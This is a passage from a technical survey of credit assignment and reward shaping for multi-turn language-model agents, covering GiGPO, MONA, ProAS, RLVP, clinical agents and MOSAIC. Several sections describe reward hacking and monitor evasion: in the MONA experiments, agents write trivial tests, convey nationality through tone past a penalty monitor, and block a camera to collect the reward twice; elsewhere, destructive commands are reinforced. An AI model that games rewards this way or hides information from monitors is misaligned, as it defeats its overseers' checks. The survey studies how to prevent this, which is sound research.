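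Discounting also makes a quick success worth more than a slow one, so a violation that speeds up success can have a higher return than the safe action, despite its penalty. Suppose a violation leads to success two turns later and the safe action leads to it twelve turns later. With γ = 0.95, the success is worth 0.90 after the violation and 0.54 after the safe action, so the penalty must exceed 0.36 for the safe action to have the higher return. Without discounting, any positive penalty would be enough.

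*MTDrive* (2026), a method for training driving models over several turns, avoids undeserved blame by giving each turn's reward only to that turn's tokens. A poor first turn then gets no credit for a good second one, but a first turn that causes a violation in the second isn't penalised for it.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

The ideal baseline for a step's return is the average return of other actions from the same situation, but sampling several new actions at every step is expensive. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, observed that rollouts of the same task often pass through the same states anyway, because agents go round in loops or return to the same web page. Their algorithm, GiGPO, uses these repeated states:

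1. Sample a group of rollouts for one task and compute each rollout's trajectory advantage Aᴱ, as GRPO does.
2. Find the environment states that occur more than once, and collect the actions taken from each.
3. Compute the discounted reward-to-go of each action.
4. Subtract the mean return for that state and divide by the standard deviation. This gives the step advantage Aˢ.
5. Add the two advantages: A = Aᴱ + ω·Aˢ.

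Feng and colleagues set the weight ω to 1 without tuning it. They illustrate the method with WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one rollout, the agent chooses the wrong item from a results page, goes back, chooses the right one and succeeds. In another, it clicks to the next page of results and fails. Choosing the right item has the highest return, choosing the wrong one has a slightly lower return because success came later, and clicking to the next page has a return of zero. GRPO would have given both item choices the same advantage.

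With Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO achieved a success rate of 86.7% on the household tasks of ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% for GRPO, and 65.0% on WebShop, compared with 56.8%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO reached 90.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and 72.8% on WebShop, compared with 66.1%. GiGPO's extra calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration. Removing either the step advantage or the trajectory advantage lowered the success rate.

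In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the distinct states in a group occurred more than once. If a state occurs only once, its step advantage is zero and GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Wu and colleagues tested GiGPO on agents that search a document collection, where exact repeats of a state are probably much rarer. GiGPO's answers scored 47.79 for word overlap with the correct ones, compared with 49.15 for GRPO. The GiGPO agent made only 1.28 searches per question on average, although many questions required facts from several documents.

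iStar doesn't need repeated states. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train a second model to prefer successful rollouts to failed ones. Each action's reward is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under this model divided by its probability under the agent's previous version. iStar normalises these rewards over all steps in the group and adds the result to the trajectory advantage. On WebShop, it raised success from 77.4% to 86.5% when added to RLOO, a relative of GRPO. In a separate test with one random seed, adding the step rewards to the outcome before computing advantages gave 81.3%, compared with 89.1% for computing the two advantages separately.

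iStar could easily reinforce violations. If destructive commands are more common in successful rollouts, the second model will learn to prefer them and will reward the agent for each one. To prevent this, a designer would have to rank the rollouts by safety as well as success.

### A harmful action in a successful rollout

Suppose two successful rollouts pass through the same state. One takes a safe action there, and the other takes a harmful action with a penalty of 0.5. Both earn a final reward of 1, and γ is 1. The returns are 1 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the step advantages are +1 and −1.

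Suppose also that the group contains two failed rollouts that never reached this state, and that the trajectory advantage depends only on the outcome. Both successful rollouts then have a trajectory advantage of +1.

| | Return | Step advantage | Trajectory advantage | Sum with ω = 1 | Sum with ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Harmful action | 0.5 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

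With equal weights, the credit for success exactly cancels the harmful action's step advantage. The update still makes the safe action more likely, which indirectly makes the harmful one somewhat less likely. But it directly lowers the harmful action's probability only if ω is greater than 1.

Raising the penalty would not help here, because with two actions the normalisation turns any difference in return into +1 and −1, so a penalty of 0.01 has the same effect as a penalty of 5. The size of the penalty matters if the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation. Feng and colleagues found this version about as successful on tasks. With it, the trajectory advantage is +0.5 and the harmful action's step advantage is −0.25, for a total of +0.25. The total becomes negative once the penalty exceeds 1.

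The ω needed also depends on how common the violation is. If a share q of the actions from a state are harmful and every rollout through that state succeeds, the normalised step advantage of a harmful action is −√((1 − q)/q). This is −1.73 when a quarter of the actions are harmful, but only −0.58 when three quarters are. A common violation therefore needs a larger ω than a rare one, and if every rollout contains the violation, the step advantage is zero.

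Failed rollouts can give a violation a positive step advantage. Suppose the two failed rollouts also passed through the shared state and took safe actions there. The four returns are now 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.375, so the harmful action has a step advantage of +0.30. Raising ω would then reinforce the violation more strongly. The harmful action's return falls below the mean only if the penalty exceeds 0.67, the same threshold, (1 − p)/(1 − q), as for a penalty on whole attempts.

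As published, GiGPO computes the trajectory advantage from all of a rollout's rewards, including any penalties. In the original example, with the failed rollouts elsewhere, the trajectory advantages of the two successes would be +1.51 and +0.30. The harmful action's total advantage would then be −0.70 even with ω = 1. But the sound steps in the same rollout would also start from +0.30 instead of +1, so they would lose most of their credit. A designer can avoid this by keeping penalties out of the trajectory advantage and raising ω, but nobody has measured how much a larger ω reduces task success. ω probably can't be very large, since success fell on every task when Feng and colleagues removed the trajectory advantage.

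### Rewards for each turn: MT-GRPO and MT-PPO

MT-GRPO creates shared states instead of waiting for them to occur. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, have the agent sample several actions from the same state at every turn. They score each action with a reward for that turn and normalise the scores to get a turn advantage Aᴵ. They also normalise the final outcomes to get an outcome advantage Aᴼ. In a task with K turns, the advantage for turn k is

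Aₖ = Aᴵₖ + α·Aᴵₖ₊₁ + … + αᴷ⁻ᵏ·Aᴼ

This has the form of a reward-to-go, with advantages in place of rewards. The factor α also determines how much success can offset the penalty for a violation. Suppose the first turn of a two-turn task has a turn advantage of −1 because of a violation, and the outcome advantage is +1. With α = 1 they cancel, as in the GiGPO example, but with α = 0.5 the first turn's total advantage is −0.5.

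The number of rollouts MT-GRPO needs grows exponentially with the number of turns. With eight actions per turn, a two-turn task needs 8 rollouts and a four-turn task needs 512. Every rollout in a group must also have the same number of turns. Wei and colleagues therefore tested MT-GRPO only on a two-turn task, in which Qwen2.5-7B searched Wikipedia once and then answered a question. The model trained with MT-GRPO got 50.1% of answers exactly right, compared with 33.5% for GRPO with the same turn rewards merged into one total. GRPO trained on the outcome alone scored zero, and its agent no longer made successful searches.

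For longer tasks, Wei and colleagues use MT-PPO, a version of PPO that assigns each turn's reward to the turn's last token. PPO needs only ordinary rollouts because a value function supplies the baseline. A token's advantage is its reward plus the change in predicted value, plus the same quantity for each later token, with less weight given to tokens further away.

An accurate value function can separate a step that leads to a violation from one that merely comes before it. Suppose the agent always succeeds, a violation costs 0.5, and the agent commits one half the time if it holds administrator credentials but never otherwise. The predicted value is 1 before it takes the credentials and 0.75 afterwards. Counting only the immediate change in value, with γ = 1, the advantages are:

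- reading a log, which doesn't affect the chance of a violation: 1 − 1 = 0
- taking the credentials: 0.75 − 1 = −0.25
- committing the violation: −0.5 + 1 − 0.75 = −0.25
- holding the credentials but not misusing them: 1 − 0.75 = +0.25

Reward-to-go from a single rollout can't make these distinctions. The difficulty is learning an accurate value function, which GRPO's designers wanted to avoid.

Wei and colleagues tested MT-PPO on search tasks of up to four turns, with the model GPT-OSS-120B grading each turn. MT-PPO got 44.7% of answers exactly right over seven sets of questions, against 43.2% for PPO with outcome rewards and 42.9% for PPO with merged rewards. The turn rewards made more difference to the output format, which was correct 99.9% of the time with MT-PPO and 89.5% with outcome-only PPO. MT-PPO also had the highest success rate in Sokoban. *Turn-PPO* (2025) cites two other studies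 in which PPO with turn-level advantages usually did better than GRPO, especially on long and complex tasks.

### Reducing blame for good steps in failed searches

Wu and colleagues found that many of the penalised steps in failed searches were probably correct, so their method, CalibAdv, reduces the penalty for them. It computes c, the share of a search step's retrieved documents that also appeared in correct rollouts for the same question, and multiplies the step's negative advantage by 1 − c. A step that retrieved only such documents gets no penalty. To stop the agent from exploiting this by repeating a useful search, CalibAdv sets c to zero for near-duplicate searches.

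The measure mostly agreed with the judgements of the model DeepSeek-V3.2, which rated 83% of steps with c = 1 as helpful, compared with 17% of steps with c = 0. With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method raised the average answer score from 49.15 to 56.70. Halving the negative advantages of all search steps, good or bad, gave 55.1, so identifying the good steps accounted for only 1.6 points of the gain.

Too many negative advantages can also destabilise training. Wu and colleagues' GRPO run collapsed after 58 of 205 updates, and its outputs became garbled text and repeated words. They suggest that when an answer is wrong, negative updates push the model away from coherent text, and there are too few positive updates to counteract this. CalibAdv therefore scales up the positive advantages for final answers until they balance the negative ones. Violation penalties add more negative advantages, so designers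 should watch for the same collapse.

Calibration could also cancel a violation penalty. If an agent finds the right documents by searching a database it has no permission to use, c is 1 and the step's negative advantage disappears. Subtracting the violation penalty after calibration would avoid this.

### ProAS: labelling steps by reasonableness and progress

*ProAS* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the advantages in both successful and failed rollouts. It starts from a graph of known successful routes through a task. A step is reasonable if it matches a transition in the graph, and advancing if it also reaches a state in the graph that the rollout has not yet visited. A step's Future-Drift, D, is the number of non-advancing steps from that step to the end of the rollout, including the step itself.

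ProAS changes the trajectory advantage A as follows:

- If A is positive, reasonable steps keep it and unreasonable steps get zero.
- If A is negative, each step gets A · D / (the average D in the rollout).

In ALFWorld, 41.6% of the steps in Qwen2.5-1.5B's successful GRPO rollouts were unreasonable, and GRPO reinforced all of them. To test whether such steps do harm, Ding and colleagues added four of them to the history of one rollout without changing the environment's state. The share of continuations that succeeded fell from 82% to 58%. In a failed rollout, they prevented the agent from repeating one of its actions and sampled 50 new continuations. Of these, 24% succeeded when the blocked action had a Future-Drift of 47, and none succeeded when it had a Future-Drift of 4. Each test used only one rollout.

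In a failed rollout of five steps with A = −1, where only the first and third steps advanced the task, the values of D are 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. Their average is 2.2, so the advantages are −1.36, −1.36, −0.91, −0.91 and −0.45. The first step made progress but gets the same large penalty as the mistake after it. Future-Drift has the same weakness as reward-to-go, because it counts the problems that follow a step whether or not the step caused them.

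| Task success | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.3% | 57.0% | 80.7% | 67.7% |
| GRPO with ProAS | 87.0% | 64.6% | 89.1% | 70.8% |
| GiGPO | 90.1% | 64.3% | 93.8% | 70.3% |
| GiGPO with ProAS | 91.9% | 66.7% | 94.3% | 70.1% |

These are averages over three seeds, using each seed's checkpoint with the highest validation score, which somewhat inflates the results for all the methods. ProAS helped GRPO considerably but added little to GiGPO.

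Most of the gain on ALFWorld came from withholding credit from unreasonable steps in successful rollouts. The smaller model reached a success rate of 83.3% with this part alone, compared with 71.6% when it only redistributed the penalties. Label quality also mattered. Success was still 77.3% when Ding and colleagues removed 40% of the graph, but random labels lowered it to 47.7%, well below plain GRPO.

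ProAS would need two changes to discourage violations. The first is a separate penalty, because ProAS gives an unreasonable step in a successful rollout an advantage of zero. This stops reinforcing a destructive command but doesn't make it less likely. The second is to keep rollouts with violations out of the graph. During training, ProAS adds the steps of new successful rollouts to the graph, leaving out only invalid transitions and loops, and a destructive command that works is a valid transition. After one corrupt success, ProAS could therefore label the command reasonable and give it full credit from then on.

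### Removing the reward for later success: MONA

Whenever a step earns credit for later rewards, training can teach an agent to prepare a violation in one step and profit from it in another. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that incentive. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains the agent to choose the action with the highest value of

r = rᴵ + rᴬ

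at the current step alone. Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer may look ahead, but must not use what actually happens afterwards. Under MONA, the destructive command in the repair example would earn nothing from the passed tests, so training would reinforce it only if the overseer approved of it or it brought an immediate reward.

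Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It was rewarded in the first step for writing correct tests, however easy, and in the second for passing them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests that a bad program could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

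The second setting shows how an agent can evade a penalty on an intermediate step. The model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent's penalties fell almost to zero, but it still used nationality by describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants. MONA's agent did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality in an application didn't affect its decisions.

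The monitor's penalty seems to have had little effect on either agent. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality through its tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention it. A low violation count after training is therefore weak evidence that the penalty worked, and in this case the count was low even though the agent was still using the information.

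The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, where an agent was supposed to push one into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could push in both and collect the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers lengthened the horizon over which the agent considered future rewards, it began to block the camera. When they added noise to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

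The approval must not depend on real outcomes. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based their approval of each summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, because this improved the frozen model's decisions.

MONA's main drawback is that an agent can't learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a mistake to top players. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough. Both of their language-model experiments had only two steps, so they don't show how much MONA would reduce performance on a long task.

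Wei and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from search experiments in which they also split rollouts into single turns and trained on each turn separately, using that turn's own reward. The agent often earned high turn rewards but gave wrong final answers. Only 29.3% of its answers were exactly right, compared with 44.7% for MT-PPO on whole rollouts. The turn-level rewards can't explain all of this gap, because training on separate turns with the final outcome as the reward also reached only 33.5%.

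MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, an agent could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Deleting somebody's directory takes one command, so MONA would discourage it only if the overseer recognised the harm.

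## Credit for progress: theorem proving and clinical triage

MONA relies on an overseer to judge whether an action will help with the rest of the task, and Ding and colleagues label progress by comparing steps with known successful routes. In some tasks, a program can measure progress directly. A proof checker counts the statements left to prove, and a test suite counts the tests that pass, so a designer can credit the agent for each step that improves the count.

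Designers pair credit for progress with violation penalties because a penalty discourages harmful steps without encouraging any particular useful one, which can lead to the inaction trap. The credit also gives the algorithm something to learn from when every attempt at a hard task fails. But if the designer gets the credit wrong, the agent can learn to earn it without finishing the task.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

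Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal and nothing for steps away from it. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the cyclist gains 1 point each round trip and can earn more by riding back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported this behaviour in 1998, when their simulated cyclist rode in circles around its starting point.

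Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved this problem with potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how near the state is to the goal. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If each step forward raises the cyclist's potential by 3, each step back lowers it by 3, and a round trip earns nothing extra.

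The proof idea is that the potentials cancel along a trajectory. For three steps with γ = 1, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

With discounting, the shaping rewards over T steps sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, each step's shaping reward subtracts the potential that the previous step added. No step follows the final state, so the designer has to set its potential to zero. The sum is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

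The same cancellation works from any state onwards. If Q(s, a) is the expected return after action a in state s, shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in s loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial Q-values have Φ added. Shaping thus gives the agent a better first guess about which states are promising.

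### Why a violation penalty has a different form

A violation penalty is meant to change which policy is best. In Shen's tasks, the attempts that earned the most task reward contained a violation, and they would have remained the best under potential-based shaping.

To see why, suppose a designer writes the penalty as a potential that is 0 before a violation and −λ after it. With γ = 1, this lowers the reward for the violating step by λ. But the potential has to return to zero at the end of the episode, so the last step adds λ back and the penalty has no effect on the total reward. To penalise the violation, the designer must leave out this final +λ.

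This also limits what progress credit can do for safety. If the policy that earns the most task reward deletes somebody's files, potential-based credit may help the agent find that policy sooner. Adding a large enough penalty to the reward makes a compliant policy optimal, and potential-based credit does not change that.

### Giving up the guarantee to learn from failures

Exact potential-based shaping has no effect on plain GRPO. All the rollouts in a group start from the same state, so shaping changes each rollout's total reward by −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group mean removes the change. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) similarly points out that if only the goal earns a reward and the final potential is zero, all failed attempts have the same return.

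To learn from failures, designers can keep the final potential and accept that this may change the best policy. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, do this for agents that carry out long programming and data tasks. Their reward is

R = 1[the agent passes the task] + 0.25 · Φ(final state)

Here Φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many stages of the work are correct. A stage can't score higher than the stages it depends on, and Φ falls if the agent destroys completed work. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight rollouts contain no success (0.95⁸). Outcome-only GRPO provides no training signal from those groups, but this reward ranks the failures by progress.

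A passing attempt always earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, but training may still reward reliable partial progress more than a chance of success. For example, a strategy that always completes 80% of the work but never passes would earn 0.2 per attempt. Training would favour it over one that passes 10% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing, which would average 0.125.

Hu and colleagues tested progress credit with Qwen3.5-9B on separate computing and mathematics tasks. Progress credit raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.29, while outcome-only training left it at 0.25. Rewarding the level of Φ at every turn, instead of the change in Φ, also gave 0.29, but the attempts were longer and more of them ran out of context before the agent submitted its work. Like the cyclist, the agent could keep earning reward without finishing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated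 bonuses favour long attempts, and that even a bonus given only once can change which attempt earns the most reward.

### Small credits can dominate training

When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO's normalisation can cancel the weight on progress credit, just as it can cancel the weights in Constrained GRPO. If four failed attempts complete 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of a task, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, whether the weight is 0.25 or 0.01. The cancellation is useful if the credit measures real progress, but harmful otherwise.

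In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) rewarded agents for predicting what they would observe next. The reward at each step was the change in prediction accuracy, so it looked like potential-based shaping, although the potential depended on the agent's own predictions. This reward could change the total return by at most 0.1, compared with 10 for success. All eleven runs that kept it under GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, prediction accuracy approached 100% while task success fell to about zero. Reducing the reward's weight tenfold made no difference, but removing the division by the standard deviation from the normalisation restored success to the level of training without the extra reward.

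Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, found a similar collapse in school mathematics. The reward was 1 for a correct answer minus up to 0.3 for length, so when every answer in a group was wrong, the shortest scored best. Accuracy fell from about 72% to 8%. It reached 75% when Yu set the advantage to zero in groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong, and stayed at 72% in a single run without division by the standard deviation. Removing the division is the better choice for a designer who wants an agent to learn from partial progress, because ignoring all-failed groups would discard the attempts that partial credit is meant to rank.

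### Credit for each proof obligation

RLVP gives progress credit in Lean proofs, where a program counts the obligations, or statements still to prove. In one algebra problem, successive steps reduce this number from three to zero. The tokens of each step that reduces the number receive +β, and the finished proof earns the outcome reward. *RLVP* calls the credit a potential but does not describe a matching deduction when the number of obligations rises. A proof step can split one obligation into several, so an agent could in principle earn extra credit by splitting obligations and then proving the parts.

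The researchers trained models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on algebra problems from miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics written in a formal language. They used two optimisers (rules for turning gradients into parameter changes), Muon and AdamW. They counted a run as diverged if its gradients exploded or its outputs lost nearly all their variety.

| Model | Training signal | Optimiser | Iterations to 90% success | Diverged runs |
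|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | With progress credit | Muon | 4.4 ± 0.5 | 0 of 5 |
| 4B | Outcome only | Muon | 7.0 ± 0.7 | 1 of 5 |
| 30B | With progress credit | Muon | 5.4 ± 1.0 | 0 of 5 |
| 30B | Outcome only | Muon | 8.5 ± 0.5 | 3 of 5 |
| 30B | Outcome only | AdamW | 19.2 ± 1.9 | 0 of 5 |

With Muon, progress credit made learning about 1.6 times as fast at both sizes. The paper also emphasises a speed-up of about 3.6 times over outcome-only training with AdamW, but that comparison changes the optimiser as well as the reward. The averages leave out diverged runs, so the figure of 8.5 comes from only two runs.

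Across both sizes, four of the ten outcome-only runs with Muon diverged, and none of the ten with progress credit did. If the credit made no difference, all four divergences would fall among the outcome-only runs about 4% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that the credit made training more reliable. It did not make the trained models noticeably better, since every configuration ended with a success rate of at least 97% among its stable runs. The researchers had also seen a 2.4-fold speed-up in one early run, but the result reversed when they repeated it with the same settings.

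Progress credit speeds up training because fewer iterations pass without an update. In a simulated file-management task with four stages, 65% of training iterations with outcome rewards alone produced no update because every attempt had failed. Dynamic sampling reduced this to 54% but required 5.6 times as many attempts. Progress credit reduced it to 8% without extra attempts.

### When no attempt makes progress

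Progress credit failed on software repair. The natural measure of progress is the share of a bug's failing tests that the agent makes pass. In two-thirds of the 48 bugs examined, only one test was failing, so this share was the same as the outcome. On the remaining bugs, all 156 attempts by a 30-billion-parameter model scored zero. With no differences in progress, the credit had no effect on the advantages. RLVP's rule scores did change behaviour on bugs that were about as hard.

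Progress credit also failed on RLVP's protected-file task, which the agent solved only after a demonstration. With progress credit alone, 76% of iterations still produced no update, and the agent never learned to read the access-control file from the rest.

### Clinical agents that choose what to ask

For an agent that gathers information, progress can mean becoming less uncertain. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained MedGemma-4B, a medical language model, in three simulated environments. In each, the patient has a hidden condition, and the agent can ask about one finding at a time before committing to a decision.

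| Environment | Findings available | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Medication refill | 12 | whether to approve, change, deny or escalate a repeat prescription |
| Acute diagnostics | 18 | how urgently to treat chest or abdominal pain |
| Dosing | 6 | no, reduced or full treatment to prevent blood clots |

The outcome reward is

R = U(condition, decision) − 0.03 · (number of questions)

where U is the value of that decision for that condition. A decision worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81. Because Murphy and Saenz built the simulator, they could calculate the optimal strategy exactly. In diagnostics it asks 3.9 questions on average and earns 0.161 more than the best fixed decision. Careful questioning is therefore already the best policy under the outcome reward, and the experiment tests whether training finds it.

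After each answer, dense credit adds λ times the fall in entropy to the training reward. Entropy measures uncertainty about the hidden condition. It is 0.69 when two conditions are equally likely and 0 when the agent is certain. Over a whole conversation, the credits add up to λ times the difference between the starting and final entropy. The final entropy doesn't have to be zero, so the credit can change the best policy. For example, it may reward a question that makes the diagnosis more certain but wouldn't affect the treatment. Murphy and Saenz don't claim that the best policy stays the same, and they evaluate every agent without the credit.

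They also tried decoupled training, which has two phases with separate updates. In the first phase, the agent can only ask questions, and it earns reward for evidence that reveals the condition. In the second, it makes a decision based on that evidence and earns the value of the decision.

These are the results in diagnostics, on 60 new patients with 12 attempts per patient. An attempt is near-optimal if its reward is within 0.03 of the optimal strategy's.

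| Training | Average reward | Reward, high-risk patients | Moderate-risk patients with a near-optimal attempt | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | .251 | .160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome only | .285 | .098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Dense credit | .313 | .157 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Decoupled, best checkpoint | .329 | .248 | 63% | 4.4 |
| Decoupled, final checkpoint | .304 | .158 | 74% | 5.0 |

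Only two of the 60 patients were high-risk, so the third column can't show that any method is safer in emergencies. The result for the 35 moderate-risk patients is better evidence for dense credit. The dense-credit and outcome-only results are averages over three training runs, but each decoupled result comes from a single run.

### Committing after one question

Outcome-only training raised the average reward but reduced the number of questions to less than half the optimal number. For one patient with an emergency, the agent asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital in half the attempts, earning 0.17. The optimal strategy was to ask four questions and choose emergency treatment, which earned 0.83. The three extra questions reduced the reward by only 0.09, but emergencies are rare, and a policy of asking fewer questions avoids this penalty for every patient.

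Dense credit corrected little of this. The agents still asked only 2.1 questions on average, and between 1.1 and 1.5 for the two high-risk patients. The formula may be partly responsible, because an alarming answer can increase uncertainty. If an answer raises the probability of an emergency from 5% to 40%, with only one alternative, entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.67 and the agent loses credit for asking a useful question. Murphy and Saenz don't test this explanation, but they suggest instead rewarding questions by how likely they are to change the best decision.

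In the refill task, the model first learned from examples of careful questioning. Reinforcement learning then undid much of what it had learned:

| Refill task | Average reward | Reward, high-risk patients | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | .318 | .195 | 2.8 |
| Then outcome only | .431 | .032 | 1.3 |
| Then dense credit | .415 | .043 | 1.6 |

This test included seven high-risk patients and one run per method. A developer who looked only at the average reward would have chosen the agent that did worst for those patients.

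Dense credit also failed to make up for missing training examples. Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the high-risk cases from the supervised data for diagnostics. The resulting model still produced at least one near-optimal attempt for each of 14 high-risk patients, although its usual attempts were poor. Training with dense credit raised its average reward on these patients from −0.285 to +0.092, but the share of patients with at least one near-optimal attempt fell from 100% to 14%. The agent had learned to avoid the worst decisions without learning the right procedure.

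### Asking low-risk patients too much

Decoupled training led to the opposite error. At its best checkpoint, the agent made a near-optimal attempt for both high-risk patients, but the share of low-risk patients with a near-optimal attempt fell from 48% to 4% because the agent kept asking questions when it should have stopped. Murphy and Saenz chose that checkpoint using the test patients, so its results look better than they would on new patients. By the end of training, the advantage on high-risk patients had disappeared and the agent was asking even more questions.

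The dosing experiments show how the weight λ affects how many questions the agent asks. In these experiments, a useful question reduces entropy by about 0.33 and carries a penalty of 0.03, so its credit exceeds the penalty only if λ is above about 0.09.

| λ | Credit for a useful question | Questions | Attempts that stopped after one question | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 91% | −.012 |
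| 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.24 | 93% | −.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 2.67 | 62% | −.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | 4.10 | 31% | −.091 |

With a λ of 0.1, the agent asked some patients too few questions and others too many, even though its average was close to the optimal strategy's 2.8. If 62% of its attempts stopped after one question, the others must have averaged more than five. Its reward was also lower than with no credit. Better questioning had little room to raise the reward in this task, because even the optimal strategy's reward is only 0.075 higher than that of the best fixed decision.

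### When progress credit supports safety

In diagnostics, the careful procedure was already the best policy, but agents trained only on outcomes didn't learn it. Credit for progress can support safety in such cases, especially if the credited step is itself a safeguard, such as asking about a contraindication or reading a permission file. The agent must take that step often enough to learn from it. A failed proof step harms nobody, so in theorem proving the credit only made learning faster and more reliable.

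Credit for progress can make the agent less safe when a violation makes progress easier. Hu and colleagues' reward depends only on the final state of the agent's workspace, so the agent earns the same credit for reaching a given state whether or not it took destructive actions on the way. Φ falls if the agent destroys its own completed work, but not if it deletes something that the task doesn't measure.

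Progress credit can reinforce violations in groups where outcome-only training would do nothing. Suppose every attempt at the repair task fails. Attempt C commits no violations and passes one of four tests, while attempt D runs a destructive command and passes three. Without progress credit, both have an advantage of zero. With Hu and colleagues' weight of 0.25, D's reward is 0.125 higher than C's, so in a group of only these two, training reinforces the destructive command and discourages the clean attempt. A violation penalty on the whole attempt would have to exceed 0.125 to reverse this. A designer who adds progress credit therefore has to choose the penalty by comparing combined rewards, including those of failed attempts.

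## Ranking whole trajectories with a judge: MOSAIC

A designer who combines a task reward with violation penalties and progress credit has to decide how to weight them. Asking a judge which of two attempts is better avoids that decision. If the judge is a language model that reads the whole attempt, it can also catch violations that no program can detect.

The judge can also take into account when an agent stopped. Suppose an agent receives a harmful request. In one run it refuses at once, and in another it opens a confidential file before refusing. A score based on the end result treats the two runs alike, although only the second did any harm. A judge that sees both runs can rank the early refusal higher. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSAIC, a training method from Microsoft Research built on such comparisons.

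Another argument for comparison is that scores bunch together. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed in *ArenaRL* that an agent's attempts become more alike as it improves, and a judge may score them all between 0.8 and 0.9. Scores for different attempts then differed about as little as repeated scores for the same attempt. GRPO's normalisation scales this noise up into full-sized advantages.

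### Plan, check, then act or refuse

A MOSAIC agent begins each turn by writing a plan. It may then write a safety check covering possible harm, irreversible effects, permission changes and anything suspicious in the last tool response. It then calls a tool, answers the user, or calls a refusal tool that ends the run and records the reason. The agent learns during training when to write a safety check.

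The training tasks come from Agent-SafetyBench, a set of about 2,000 tasks. Some are harmful, some harmless, and some can be done either safely or unsafely. The agent attempts each task four times, and GPT-4o compares all six pairs of attempts. GPT-4o is told that the agent should refuse harmful tasks immediately, never refuse harmless ones, and should prefer helpful completion to refusal in borderline cases.

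An attempt earns 1 for each win, 0.5 for each tie and 0 for each loss. The sum is the alignment reward r_align, which runs from 0 to 3. The full reward is

R = r_align + r_fmt − p_len

The format reward r_fmt runs from 0 to 2 and depends only on whether the output is well formed. The length penalty p_len is max(0, (L − 400)/400) for a turn of L tokens. A turn of 1,000 tokens loses 1.5, which is more than an attempt gains by beating another. GRPO converts R into advantages in the usual way.

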